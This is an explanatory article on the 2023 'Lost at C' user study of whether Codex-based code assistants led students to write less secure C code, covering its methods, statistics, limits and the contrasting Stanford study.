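# "Lost at C": the 2023 user study of AI code assistants and security bugs

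## Why the study was done: insecure suggestions from Copilot

*Lost at C*, by Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), is a randomized experiment on whether programmers write less secure code when a language model gives them suggestions. The researchers found little difference. Among 58 students writing a small program in C, those with suggestions produced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above that of students without them. The New York University team presented the work at the 2023 USENIX Security conference.

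Before *Lost at C*, there was good reason to expect that code assistants would make software less secure. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, the best-known code assistant of the time, and found that about 40% of the programs it completed were vulnerable. Copilot then gained 400,000 users in the two months after its public release in June 2022. The earlier test could not show whether those users were adding more vulnerabilities to their software, catching the bad suggestions, or making mistakes they would have made on their own.

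### How a code assistant completed code in 2022

A code assistant uses a language model to suggest or write code for a programmer. Copilot ran inside the programmer's text editor. As the programmer typed, it sent part of the file and the cursor position to a server, where a model descended from OpenAI's Codex continued the text. The editor displayed the continuation at the cursor, and the programmer could accept, change or ignore it.

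The model had learned from a very large body of public code to predict which token (a chunk of about four characters, on average) tends to follow a given run of tokens. After `int main(int argc, char *` it would most likely produce `argv`, because that sequence is so common in C programs. It then added the new token to its input and predicted the next one, repeating this until it had written a line or a whole function. This procedure favours common code, whether or not that code is good.

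Sandoval and colleagues describe two ways the procedure leads to security bugs. First, public code includes outdated practices. Programmers once used the MD5 function to protect stored passwords. Cryptographers have since broken it, but the old code is still online, so models went on suggesting MD5. Second, a line of code can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Writing text into a block of memory with the C function `snprintf` is normally fine, but the same line is a vulnerability if the program has just given that memory back to the system.

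### CWEs and the memory bugs of C

Security researchers classify such mistakes with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each type of weakness has a number, and "CWE" can mean either the catalogue or a single entry in it. MITRE also publishes a yearly "Top 25" of the most dangerous types. The entries range from broad to narrow and overlap, so a single flaw can carry several numbers. Pearce and colleagues, for example, find five CWEs in a few lines of C that ask the user how many items a shopping list should hold, then reserve memory for that many without checking the answer.

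C makes some of the worst weaknesses easy to commit. A C program reaches memory through pointers, variables that hold an address, and the programmer has to reserve memory, stay inside it and release it by hand. The usual C compilers do little to check any of this by default, whereas newer languages such as Go and Rust check much more. Sandoval and colleagues chose C for that reason, and cite a count in which memory errors make up about 70% of the CWEs that Microsoft assigns each year. Three of these errors matter most here:

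- An out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) puts data past the end, or before the start, of the memory that the program reserved for it. Example: `int a[4]; a[4] = 7;` writes to a fifth slot of an array that has four, since C counts from zero.
- A use after free (CWE-416) touches memory that the program has already released. Example: `free(p); p->count = 1;`
- A null pointer dereference (CWE-476) follows a pointer that leads nowhere. Example: `item *p = malloc(sizeof(item)); p->count = 1;` goes wrong whenever `malloc`, the function that reserves memory, finds none to give and returns the empty value NULL.

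A null pointer usually just crashes the program. The other two can be far worse, because an attacker who controls what goes into the wrong piece of memory can sometimes make the machine run code they choose.

### "Asleep at the Keyboard"

Pearce and colleagues released their study as a preprint in August 2021 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues published a shorter version in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2025, with no new measurements.

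The researchers wrote 89 scenarios, each a small unfinished program in which an obvious way of filling the gap would introduce one particular CWE. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions per scenario. After repairing trivial slips such as a missing brace, they threw out duplicates and completions that would not compile, which left 1,689 programs. They used CodeQL, a GitHub tool that scans source code for known bad patterns, to check the programs from 57 scenarios. They checked those from the other 32 by hand, including all the hardware designs, for which no suitable scanner existed.

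The marking was lenient in two respects. A program counted as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness its scenario was about. If Copilot built a dangerous database query but stopped before using it, the program passed. Nobody checked whether the programs did what the prompt asked.

| What the scenarios varied | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of weakness (C and Python) | 54 | 1,084 | 477 | 44% |
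| Details of one prompt (Python) | 17 | 407 | 152 | 37% |
| Hardware design (Verilog) | 18 | 198 | 56 | 28% |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 | 41% |

Copilot also ranked its completions by confidence, and a hurried user would take the top-ranked one. That completion was vulnerable in 35 of the 89 scenarios (39%), so the ranking offered almost no protection.

The type of weakness made a large difference. For null pointer dereferences, 58 of 66 programs were vulnerable, nearly always because Copilot used the result of `malloc` without checking it for NULL. The figure was 21 of 60 for out-of-bounds writes and 17 of 61 for use after free. In one of the out-of-bounds cases, Copilot's preferred completion turned decimal numbers into text and stored each in a space of 32 characters, although such a number can need 48. Programs in C were vulnerable more often than programs in Python, 50% against 38%. Only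 one of the 54 scenarios, a Python function that redirects web requests for an approved domain, gave no vulnerable program at all. (A sentence in the reprinted *Asleep at the Keyboard?* has every scenario producing at least one, which its own table contradicts.)

To see how the prompt affected security, the researchers took one task, a Python function that removes an email address from a database, and changed one detail of the prompt at a time. They looked for SQL injection, a weakness that lets text an attacker types into a form run as a database command. The original prompt produced 6 vulnerable programs out of 25. Adding the words "in a secure manner" to the comment produced 10 out of 25, but with so few samples the increase could easily be chance, and the researchers acknowledge that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions. Changing another database function already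 in the file made a difference too large to attribute to chance. None of 18 completions was vulnerable when that function was written safely, compared with 17 of 18 when it was open to SQL injection.

This is expected of a system that continues text in the style of what came before, and it has held up in much newer systems. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and build a project's code on their own. They set 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, each in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure.

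The hardware scenarios were in Verilog, a language for describing circuits that made up much less of Copilot's training data. Little can be concluded from the lower rate of insecure programs there, 28%, because Copilot often failed to write valid Verilog, producing only 198 usable programs out of a possible 450, and because the scenarios tested for different weaknesses.

### Where unaided models stand in 2026

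The 40% figure no longer describes what models write; *Technical Perspective*, the commentary printed with the 2025 version, ties the results to Copilot's technical preview. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave 32 models 119 small tasks in five languages, without mentioning security, and ran every program against ordinary tests and an attack. For the newest flagship models in their sample, the share of programs that worked but did not withstand the attack ranged from 13% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro). Every family of models wrote more secure code than it used to, but none had closed the gap between working code and secure code. C was the worst language for 27 of the 32 models. The persistent problems in C were unchecked file paths and unescaped text in web pages, while the tasks on memory safety had the lowest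 failure rate of all. Other tests give very different results. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 vulnerability scenarios, and the best of six agents, Claude Fable 5, produced working and secure code for only 25.1% of them. (Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which was in the test.) In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), the agent Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 reached 86.7% on 48 tasks. The models differ, but the choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference in scores.

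### From suggestions to finished software

Pearce and colleagues chose tasks in which a naive solution would be insecure. This is a sensible way to look for vulnerabilities, but it makes the 40% figure a poor estimate of how common they are in ordinary code. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are artificial, but NYU announced the result under the headline *CCS researchers find Github CoPilot generates vulnerable code 40% of the time*, which doesn't mention how the tasks were chosen. Sandoval and colleagues cite a test by Siddiq and colleagues that found certain CWEs in around 2% of Copilot's completions on HumanEval, a set of general programming exercises unrelated to security. The two studies used different scanners, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the scanners are unlikely to explain the whole twentyfold gap.

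The 2021 study also had no human baseline. Copilot's code did not check the result of `malloc` in most of the programs where it mattered, but the study did not measure how often students or professionals omit the same check. The model learned from code that people wrote, so people may omit it just as often. If they do, an assistant that omits it adds no risk. The study could not show whether this was the case or whether Copilot was much worse than the programmers it was helping.

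In the 2021 count, each completion went straight from the model to the scanner without anyone editing it, an arrangement that Sandoval and colleagues call autopilot. In practice, a programmer can edit or reject the model's suggestions, so the code they submit may be quite different. Their involvement could make the code less secure or more secure. Some programmers trust the tool too much and accept bugs they would never have written themselves, while others accept only the suggestions that look right and use the time they save to fix the rest. Some of the vulnerable programs in the 2021 count would not have worked, so a programmer who ran them would have had to rewrite them, and might or might not have removed the weakness in the process.

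None of this makes the 40% wrong as a measurement of Copilot's suggestions in risky places. But it does mean that larger or more careful tests of the same kind, including those from 2026, cannot show whether assistants make finished software less secure. Testing that requires people to write the same program, some with an assistant and some without. Hammond Pearce, Ramesh Karri and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, three of the five researchers behind the 2021 figure, joined Gustavo Sandoval, Teo Nys and Siddharth Garg to run that experiment.

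## How the experiment was run

### The participants

Sandoval and colleagues recruited students from two New York University courses, one on operating systems and one on application security, and from an informal student chat group on Discord. The pay was $50. In total 105 people signed up, and the researchers assigned them at random to the control group or the assisted group. Only 58 submitted code, 29 in each group, and the other 47 dropped out. (The paper is not quite consistent on this. Its count of programs that failed to compile assumes 28 control and 30 assisted participants, which is also the split on slides from September 2022.)

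| | Control | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 16 | 17 |
| of whom second-year | 2 | 7 |
| Postgraduates | 12 | 11 |
| Others, such as recent graduates | 1 | 1 |
| Had programmed in C before | 23 | 21 |
| First time programming in C | 3 | 4 |
| First linked list in C | 15 | 14 |
| Had already taken a course on data structures or algorithms | 21 | 24 |

The course requirements should have ensured that everyone knew some C, but seven participants said they had never used it. The two groups were similar on most of these measures. The assisted group had more second-year students, who are presumably less experienced, so any effect of this difference would have made the assistant look worse. On their conference slides, Sandoval and colleagues call the 58 participants a representative sample of computer science students. That claim is too strong for a group of volunteers from two courses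 and a chat group.

The researchers recruited current and former students of two members of their team. To avoid pressuring anyone, they let only one researcher, who taught none of the participants, know who had enrolled. *Security Implications of Large Language Model Code Assistants* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the study, describes this arrangement in an appendix on ethics. According to the preprint, the advertisement asked whether one group would outperform the other, and the researchers told recruits in conversation that they might measure the time taken, whether the code worked, and security issues.

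The participants knew that someone might check their code for security bugs. They also knew which group they were in, because the instruction video told them whether to expect AI suggestions. Both groups heard the same thing about security, but it may have affected the assisted group more, by giving those students a reason to read the suggestions more critically than they normally would.

OpenAI, which made the model, gave the researchers access to it throughout the study. A grant from the US National Science Foundation paid for part of the research.

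### The shopping list

Participants had two weeks, though a small minority in both groups took longer, and they did not have to finish the whole task to get paid. They worked on their own computers, through a browser window that showed a Linux desktop with the editor Visual Studio Code. They could search the web, including the programming forum Stack Overflow, but could not ask other people for help. The researchers preferred these conditions to a supervised laboratory session because they were closer to real work, although they gave the researchers less control. The control group kept IntelliSense, the editor's ordinary feature for completing the names of functions and variables, so the study compared programmers who had a language model with programmers who had the usual tools.

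The task was to complete a C program that stores a shopping list as a singly linked list. Each item sits in its own piece of memory, called a node, which holds the item's name, price and quantity, along with a pointer to the next node. To reach an item, the program has to start at the first node and follow the pointers from there.

The researchers supplied the function that creates an empty list, and the students had to write eleven more. Four of these add, update, remove or swap items at given positions. The rest find the most expensive item, calculate the total cost, merge items with the same name, turn one item into text, print the whole list, save it to a file and load it back. Students also received a description of each function and eleven basic tests they could run on their code.

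The researchers made the interface awkward on purpose. When Brendan Dolan-Gavitt presented the work of Sandoval and colleagues in September 2022, the slide about the task had the heading "The Worst Singly Linked List API". (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions through which other code uses a program.) Positions in the list start at 1 instead of the usual 0, so it is easy to stop one node too early or too late. The functions also return nothing but a code for success or failure. If there is an actual result, the function has to write it to an address that the caller supplies. To find the most expensive item, for example, students had to complete this function:

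```c
int list_find_highest_price_item_position(node *head, int *pos);
```

The function has to store the position wherever `pos` points, and `pos` may be NULL. Returning the position would be simpler. The functions that add or remove items are even more awkward because they receive a pointer to the pointer to the first node, and either pointer could be NULL.

Storing item names was another source of bugs. The function that adds an item receives the name as a pointer, and the memory it points to may not stay valid. If a student stores that pointer in the new node, the program works in a quick test. But if the caller later frees the memory, the list still points to it, and reading the name is a use after free. Storing a copy of the name avoids this.

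Participants could introduce a different bug in `list_item_to_string`, the function that turns an item into text. The function writes into memory that the caller has already reserved, and it must not write more than that memory can hold. The limit is set on a separate line near the top of the file, `#define MAX_ITEM_PRINT_LEN 100`, which the researchers describe as easy to miss.

A task with this many traps gives a small study more bugs to count, but it can also make the results harder to interpret. In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, a look back at the experiment, Sandoval (2026) points out that people write many bugs in C with or without an assistant, and that a high error rate in both groups can hide a difference between them. *Lost at C* also notes that frustrated students may have submitted worse code than they were capable of.

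### The assistant

The researchers built their own assistant as an extension for the editor and modelled it on Copilot. It worked as follows:

1. The student stops typing for 750 milliseconds.
2. The extension collects the text before the cursor, working backwards until it has up to 1,800 tokens.
3. It sends this text to code-cushman-001, one of OpenAI's Codex models.
4. The model continues the text by at most 64 tokens, which is roughly 250 characters, or a few lines of C.
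5. The editor shows the continuation in grey italics. The student accepts it with the space bar or rejects it by typing on.

Sandoval and colleagues chose code-cushman-001 because it was OpenAI's fastest code model and responded about as quickly as Copilot. The 64-token limit also sped up responses and made the model less likely to continue past the function the student was writing.

The researchers set the temperature to 0.6. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero it always picks the most likely one, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. All students started from the same file, so at a very low temperature many of them would have seen the same suggestions. The researchers also cite earlier results in which 0.6 gave the best chance that at least one of ten attempts would work. That is a slightly odd standard here, since students saw one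 suggestion at a time.

The assistant had no access to the project's other files, including the one that defined a node, so it had to guess the names of a node's fields until the student had used them. Two students in the assisted group got around this by pasting the definition into their own file as a comment.

The system recorded every suggestion and whether the student accepted it, and it saved a copy of the student's file every 60 seconds. It did not record individual keystrokes, so the researchers could not follow every edit between copies.

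### The autopilot programs

For comparison, the researchers also made 30 programs on autopilot, ten with each of three OpenAI models: code-cushman-001, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002.

A script worked through the unfinished file from top to bottom. For each function, it gave the model the function's declaration and as much of the preceding file as would fit, including any code the model had already written, and requested up to 512 tokens. If the result did not compile, the script tried again, up to ten times. If no attempt compiled, it kept the original file's placeholder, which only reports failure. The researchers' only change to the starting file was to add the comment that the two students had thought of, because the models would have produced unusable code without it.

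This procedure imitates a programmer who accepts anything that compiles. The script asked for whole functions and retried the ones that failed, while students in the assisted group got a few lines at a time, so the two groups differed in more than whether a human was involved. The autopilot group's security figures come from only five of its 30 programs, all from code-cushman-001, because reading the code by hand took the researchers too long.

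### The security audit

In the 2021 study, CodeQL had to look for only one known weakness in each program. The shopping list program could contain many different weaknesses, and Sandoval and colleagues found that CodeQL raised too many false alarms and missed too many real bugs.

The researchers also considered fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. But a single bug can cause many different crashes, and there is no reliable way to sort crashes automatically by cause. A crash also stops the program before it reaches any bugs further along, so the bug count would have been too low.

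Three of the researchers read the code together, one function at a time, without seeing which group each program came from. They used compiler messages and test results to help find problems. They marked each bug with a comment in the code and gave it a CWE number. Reviewing the 63 programs took 22 hours over one week, or about 21 minutes per program, for a total of 66 person-hours. They found 67 different kinds of bug.

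The researchers expected each function to check every pointer it received for NULL, because the interface does not guarantee that callers will pass valid arguments. This standard was strict, since plenty of ordinary C code omits such checks. For example, the standard function `strlen`, which measures the length of a text, assumes that its pointer is valid. A careful reviewer may still want the checks, but under this rule a program can be marked for many bugs that are of little use to an attacker.

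### An example: `list_item_to_string`

One second-year student in the assisted group, who had written C before and had taken an algorithms course, submitted `list_item_to_string` exactly as the assistant suggested it. The researchers found three weaknesses in it. This reconstruction has the same three:

```c
int list_item_to_string(node *head, char *str) {
    if (head == NULL)
        return EXIT_FAILURE;
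    sprintf(str, "%d * %s @ $%.2f price ea",
            head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
    return EXIT_SUCCESS;
}
```

The function `sprintf` fills in the quantity, name and price and writes the resulting text to the memory at `str`.

- If `str` is NULL, there is nowhere to write. This is a null pointer dereference (CWE-476), number 11 on MITRE's Top 25 for 2022, so it counts as severe.
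- If the item has no name, `sprintf` receives NULL where it expects text, and the C language does not define what happens next. This is reliance on undefined behaviour (CWE-758). It is a minor problem, because with the usual libraries the program just prints "(null)".
- If the name is too long, `sprintf` keeps writing past the end of the reserved memory. This is an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), number 1 on the list and the most serious of the three, because the name can come from a user.

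Suppose the caller has reserved 100 bytes and someone adds one $2.00 item with a 120-letter name. The full text is 141 characters long, and the zero byte that C adds to mark the end brings it to 142 bytes. The last 42 bytes overwrite whatever comes after the reserved memory.

The student's function nevertheless passed the basic tests. It failed the researchers' own larger set of 43 tests, one of which passes NULL as `str`. A safe version looks like this:

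```c
int list_item_to_string(node *head, char *str) {
    if (head == NULL || str == NULL || head->item_name == NULL)
        return EXIT_FAILURE;
    snprintf(str, MAX_ITEM_PRINT_LEN, "%d * %s @ $%.2f price ea",
             head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
    return EXIT_SUCCESS;
}
```

The new checks fix the two NULL problems. `snprintf` prevents the out-of-bounds write because, unlike `sprintf`, it takes a maximum length. With a limit of 100, it writes at most 99 characters and the closing zero byte, and cuts off the rest.

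### Checking the audit

When people label data by hand, researchers often have two of them work separately, then calculate how often they agree. Sandoval and colleagues saw no need for this because the three readers marked every bug together. Reading together settles disagreements, but it doesn't show how many bugs another three readers would have marked differently. That would be useful to know because the standard depends so much on judgement.

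The blinding may also have been imperfect. In a draft of the paper, partly reproduced on the September 2022 slides, Sandoval and colleagues wrote that they noticed some unusually repetitive programs during the audit and thought a language model might be the reason. If they suspected this while still marking, they could have guessed which group some of the programs came from. Nothing suggests that they marked those programs differently.

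Other researchers can check the marking because the public dataset contains every submitted program with the auditors' comments in place, along with a database of the bugs and anonymous answers to the questionnaire. Sandoval and colleagues released a first version in October 2022, including a web page that shows which lines of each assisted program came from the model. The full version adds the analysis scripts and, according to Sandoval and colleagues' guide to it, the complete record of what the editor sent to the model and what came back. The scripts for the main results each run in under a minute. Repeating the audit would take another 66 person-hours, and repeating the whole user study would take about a month.

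## What the study found and how far the numbers go

### Working code

Students with the assistant got slightly more of the program working, but the difference could be due to chance. Because 19 of the 58 submissions did not compile as a whole, Sandoval and colleagues tested each function separately. They combined it with their own correct versions of all the others, so that a mistake in the function that adds items, for example, could not make the function that removes them fail its tests. Functions that did not compile failed automatically. So did functions that a student had left untouched, because the placeholder in the starting file always reports failure and would otherwise have passed the tests where that is the right answer.

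The assisted group was ahead on all four measures: functions attempted, functions that compiled, basic tests passed and expanded tests passed. In the paper's tables, 123 of its functions passed the basic tests, compared with 92 in the control group, or about one more per student. The assisted students also wrote more code (280.9 lines on average, against 247.5) and tended to finish sooner. None of the differences in working code or length was statistically significant. Sandoval and colleagues nevertheless call the assisted group "6-10% more productive" on their 2023 conference slides, although they acknowledge in the paper that they did not measure productivity directly.

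The autopilot programs, which the models wrote alone, did about as well as the assisted students' programs, passing slightly fewer of the basic tests and slightly more of the expanded ones.

### Security bugs per line of code

Students completed different amounts of the program, so a simple count of bugs would favour those who wrote the least. The researchers instead calculated a rate for each participant:

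```
                  CWEs in the participant's valid functions
CWEs per line  =  -----------------------------------------
                     lines of code in those functions
```

"Lost at C" measured bugs as CWEs per line of valid code. A student with 30 CWEs in 200 valid lines has a rate of 0.15, which is also the average the paper reports. The study calculated the rate in four ways, counting either all CWEs or only severe ones, and treating a function as valid either if it compiled or only if it also passed its tests. The assisted group had the lower mean on all four. The largest gap was 22%, for severe CWEs in functions that passed.

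With so few students, a lower mean is weak evidence by itself, and an ordinary significance test would not help much because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Sandoval and colleagues therefore borrowed the non-inferiority test from medicine, where researchers use it to check that a new treatment's side effects are not much worse than the old one's. They started from the assumption that the assisted group's rate was more than 10% above the control group's, then tested whether the data were strong enough to reject it.

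If the control group averages 10 severe CWEs per 100 lines, the limit is 11. If the assisted group averages 9 and the margin of error reaches 10, the assistant passes. In a smaller study with the same averages, the margin of error might reach 12, and the assistant would fail even though the students who used it did better on average.

For severe CWEs in functions that compiled, the test gave p = 0.04, meaning that a result at least this favourable to the assistant would occur about 4% of the time if the assistant really made the rate 10% worse. For functions that passed their tests, p was 0.06, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers call both results significant in the text, but in the figure caption they call the second only "weakly significant". The 22% gap, the study's most impressive number, comes from this second, less certain measure.

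The evidence for the first result is not very strong either. According to the guide to the data, the researchers' script runs the test on all four measures, and Sandoval and colleagues claim significance for two. The more tests a study runs, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by chance. A strict correction for four tests would lower the cutoff to 0.0125, and the first result, with a p-value of 0.04, would miss it.

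### What "no more than 10%" means

Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% margin is a judgement about how much extra risk is acceptable. They took the figure from common practice in medical studies, note that software security has no agreed equivalent, and published their data partly so that others could try different margins. A stricter margin of 5% would have given a p-value above 0.04, and perhaps above 0.05.

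The researchers may also have settled on the non-inferiority test late. This matters because a margin is more convincing when researchers set it before they see the data. When Brendan Dolan-Gavitt presented the work in September 2022, Sandoval and colleagues summed up the security result as "no discernible difference", limited by the small sample, with "maybe a slight trend" in favour of the model. In draft pages on the slides, they described the security result as less conclusive than the one on working code, and the security results shown there do not include a non-inferiority test.

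The wording became firmer in the published version, although the participants were the same 58 students. Sandoval and colleagues write in the abstract that the AI-assisted group produced critical bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's, "indicating the use of LLMs [large language models] does not introduce new security risks". The 10% limit is a fair description of the p = 0.04 result, but the claim about new risks goes further than the test can support, since an assistant that made code 5% less secure could also pass it.

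A rate per line also doesn't show the total number of bugs. The assisted group's compiling functions contained 443 severe CWEs, compared with 306 in the control group, mainly because more of the assisted group's functions compiled (226 against 169). Compiling more functions counts in the assistant's favour, but whoever maintains the finished software would still have more bugs to find.

### Security bugs per function

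All the students worked on the same functions, so their code can also be compared function by function. The table shows severe CWEs in functions that compiled.

| Function | Control: CWEs / functions | Rate | Assisted: CWEs / functions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an item | 61 / 20 | 3.05 | 88 / 26 | 3.38 |
| Update an item | 38 / 14 | 2.71 | 88 / 24 | 3.67 |
| Remove an item | 49 / 13 | 3.77 | 74 / 19 | 3.89 |
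| Swap two items | 26 / 12 | 2.17 | 43 / 20 | 2.15 |
| Turn an item into text | 47 / 21 | 2.24 | 56 / 26 | 2.15 |
| Merge duplicates | 20 / 12 | 1.67 | 14 / 15 | 0.93 |
| Load from a file | 19 / 12 | 1.58 | 27 / 17 | 1.59 |
| Find the most expensive item | 14 / 14 | 1.00 | 12 / 19 | 0.63 |
| Calculate the total cost | 12 / 13 | 0.92 | 14 / 16 | 0.88 |
| Print the list | 16 / 24 | 0.67 | 22 / 27 | 0.81 |
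| Save to a file | 4 / 14 | 0.29 | 5 / 17 | 0.29 |
| Sum of the rows | 306 / 169 | 1.81 | 443 / 226 | 1.96 |

The assisted group did clearly worse on `list_update_item_at_pos`, which updates an item, and clearly better on `list_deduplicate`, which merges duplicates. The two groups differed little on most of the other functions.

Sandoval and colleagues suggest that, among functions that passed their tests, the assisted group did worse at printing, saving and loading, and better where the logic or the pointers were more complicated. The numbers are too small to support this. Only four students in each group wrote a loading function that passed, and those functions had 8 severe CWEs in the assisted group and 6 in the control group. For saving, the assisted group had two bugs and the control group had one.

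The sums in the last row differ from the totals printed in the preprint, which are 290 severe CWEs in 139 functions for the control group and 451 in 204 for the assisted group. The printed CWE counts match an earlier version of the table, so they may be left over from it, but the function counts match neither version, and the discrepancy is unresolved. The number of severe CWEs per function was higher in the assisted group, by 8% using the row sums and 6% using the printed totals.

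Part of that gap arises because the assisted group completed relatively more of the functions in which everyone made many mistakes, such as updating an item. If all eleven functions count equally, the averages are almost the same, at 1.82 for the control group and 1.85 for the assisted group.

Even so, the assistant's advantage per line has disappeared. One possible reason is that assisted students wrote longer functions, which would lower their rate per line for the same number of bugs. The September 2022 draft offers some support for this, as it found a larger share of repeated text in the assisted group's files, though the difference was only borderline significant. The per-line measure also gives every student equal weight, while the sums give more weight to students who completed more functions. When everyone has the same functions to write, bugs per function is arguably the fairer comparison,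 and on that measure the two groups look about equal.

### Kinds of bugs

The most common weakness in both groups was the null pointer dereference, which accounted for 158 of the control group's 306 severe CWEs and 183 of the assisted group's 443. Most students missed some of the NULL checks that the researchers expected.

These bugs matter for the comparison because they are often the least dangerous of the severe bugs, and the assisted group had fewer of them per function. Without them, the control group had 0.88 severe CWEs per compiling function and the assisted group had 1.15, or 31% more. Weighting all eleven functions equally reduces the gap to about 25%. Much of the gap comes from uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), which here mostly means memory leaks, where a program never releases memory it no longer needs. Use after free also contributed, with 57 cases in 226 assisted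 functions compared with 30 in 169 control functions.

This comparison is only suggestive, because it singles out one kind of bug after the results are known and has no significance test. But it is a reason not to treat the overall rate as the whole result, since a student who adds a NULL check but forgets to copy a name has the same bug count as one who copies the name but forgets the check.

Out-of-bounds writes, the most serious type on MITRE's list, were about equally common in the two groups. Most came from the function that turns an item into text, where the assisted group averaged one per function and the control group 0.76. Of the 47 versions of this function that compiled, 33 passed the basic tests. Those 33 contained 32 out-of-bounds writes, so the tests did little to reveal the problem to students.

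### Where the bugs came from

The researchers used recordings from the editor to determine whether a student or the assistant had written each bug. A script marked which lines of a finished program matched a suggestion, and the researchers then checked the bugs by hand, because students had often edited the suggestions they accepted. Of 564 bugs in the assisted group's code, 63% were in code that students wrote and 36% came from suggestions.

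Each source's share of the bugs is close to its share of the lines, so a line from the model was about as likely to contain a bug as a line from a student. Replacing some of a student's code with equally buggy code should change the bug rate very little, which fits the similar results of the two groups.

Sandoval and colleagues also followed one bug in detail: storing an item name without copying it, which can lead to a use after free. The difference is a single function call:

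```c
new_node->item_name = item_name;          /* keeps the caller's pointer */
new_node->item_name = strdup(item_name);  /* makes a copy */
```

The researchers chose this bug because a simple text search can find it. They searched the suggestions and the saved copies of each file to find where the bug first appeared. Their table lists 24 assisted participants whose final program contained it.

For 17 of the 24 students, the bug first appeared in a suggestion. The other seven wrote it themselves first, and the model later suggested it to most of them. Altogether, the model suggested the bug 230 times and students accepted it 53 times. One student saw it in 69 suggestions, accepted five and submitted a program with four copies. Another accepted ten and submitted five copies. A third student never received the suggestion but still wrote the bug three times.

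The students who accepted the most buggy suggestions also tended to have the most copies of those bugs in their final programs. Sandoval and colleagues take this as a sign that a model that tends to suggest buggy code may lead programmers to write it. Programmers probably influence the model's suggestions too, since a model tends to repeat insecure code already in the file.

In the recordings, students changed details such as variable names in the suggestions they accepted, but often left the bugs in place. This is also evidence against the idea that programmers would use the time they save to fix bugs. The researchers propose that editors highlight risky lines as the programmer works.

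### Limits of the study

All 47 dropouts left after the researchers had assigned the groups, so randomization cannot rule out bias from their leaving. If struggling students were more likely to give up without an assistant, the control group would have ended up with stronger programmers, making the assistant look worse than it was. The bias could also run the other way. The two groups ended up the same size, which is mildly reassuring, but they could still have differed in ability.

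Sandoval and colleagues defend their use of students by citing earlier work that found no difference between students and experienced developers in how securely they code. They also compare their 0.15 bugs per line with a reported figure of 0.07, and consider the higher rate reasonable given the time constraints. The 0.07 comes from a 2015 company blog post, so it is a rough comparison at best. Neither argument shows whether professionals respond to suggestions the way students do, which is more relevant. An experienced C programmer might notice the missing copy of an item name at once, or might trust the assistant more after months of using it.

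The researchers accept that the result could differ for another language or task, and they call for larger studies with more varied participants. In his June 2026 look back, Sandoval gives a more careful reading than the abstract's, and one that fits the data better. He describes the assistant as "basically security-neutral" in this task, but adds that the result could be the reverse for server-side web code, where the main dangers are injection attacks and faulty login checks rather than memory errors. He also points out that code no worse than the control group's is not necessarily safe, since both groups wrote plenty of bugs.

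## The Stanford study and later experiments with programmers

At about the same time as the NYU experiment, a team at Stanford University studied the same question and reached the opposite conclusion. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants with a code assistant "wrote significantly less secure code" than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The results point in that direction, but the statistical evidence is no stronger than it is for the NYU result.

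### How the Stanford study worked

Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people from two American universities and four companies, and kept 47 after some failed a screening question or quit. Two-thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned about twice as many people to the assisted group as to the control group, partly because they wanted to watch many people use the assistant. The assisted group had 33 people and the control group only 14, so each control participant accounts for seven percentage points in that group's results.

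Participants had up to two hours for a set of short tasks, and they knew that the tasks were about security. The study analysed five:

1. Encrypt and decrypt a text with a given key (Python).
2. Sign a message with a given key, so that others can verify who sent it (Python).
3. Open a file, but only if it is inside a certain directory (Python).
4. Add a student's name and age to a database (JavaScript).
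5. Turn a number into text with commas, such as "7,000,000" (C).

The researchers dropped a sixth task, displaying a user's text in a web browser, because the instructions had been too vague.

The assistant used OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 and appeared in a panel separate from the code editor. Participants typed a request, read the response and copied whatever they wanted into their program. They could also adjust the model's temperature and the length of its responses. Both groups could search the web.

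Two raters marked each answer as secure, partially secure or insecure, with a few extra grades for the C task. Some answers got no security rating because they were blank, did not run or relied on an unknown library.

### Results by task

The control group had a larger share of secure answers on every task except the one in C. The table leaves out answers with lesser flaws and answers without a rating.

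| Task | Secure: assisted | Secure: control | Insecure: assisted | Insecure: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a text | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open a file | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add to a database | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Number to text (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

On the encryption task, assisted participants more often used trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another. The usual mistake on the signing task was using a weak source of random numbers, which resulted from the software library the assistant had picked. Only one of the 33 assisted participants signed messages securely, compared with three of the 14 in the control group. Part of that gap arises because 36% of assisted answers got no security rating, compared with 14% of control answers.

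In the file task, one participant asked the assistant for a function that would refuse files outside the directory `/safedir`, and accepted a plausible answer that only checked whether the path began with that name. The check lets through `/safedir/../secrets.txt`, which is outside `/safedir` because the two dots mean "go up one directory". Participants who solved this task securely tended to know about the problem already or to find out about it online.

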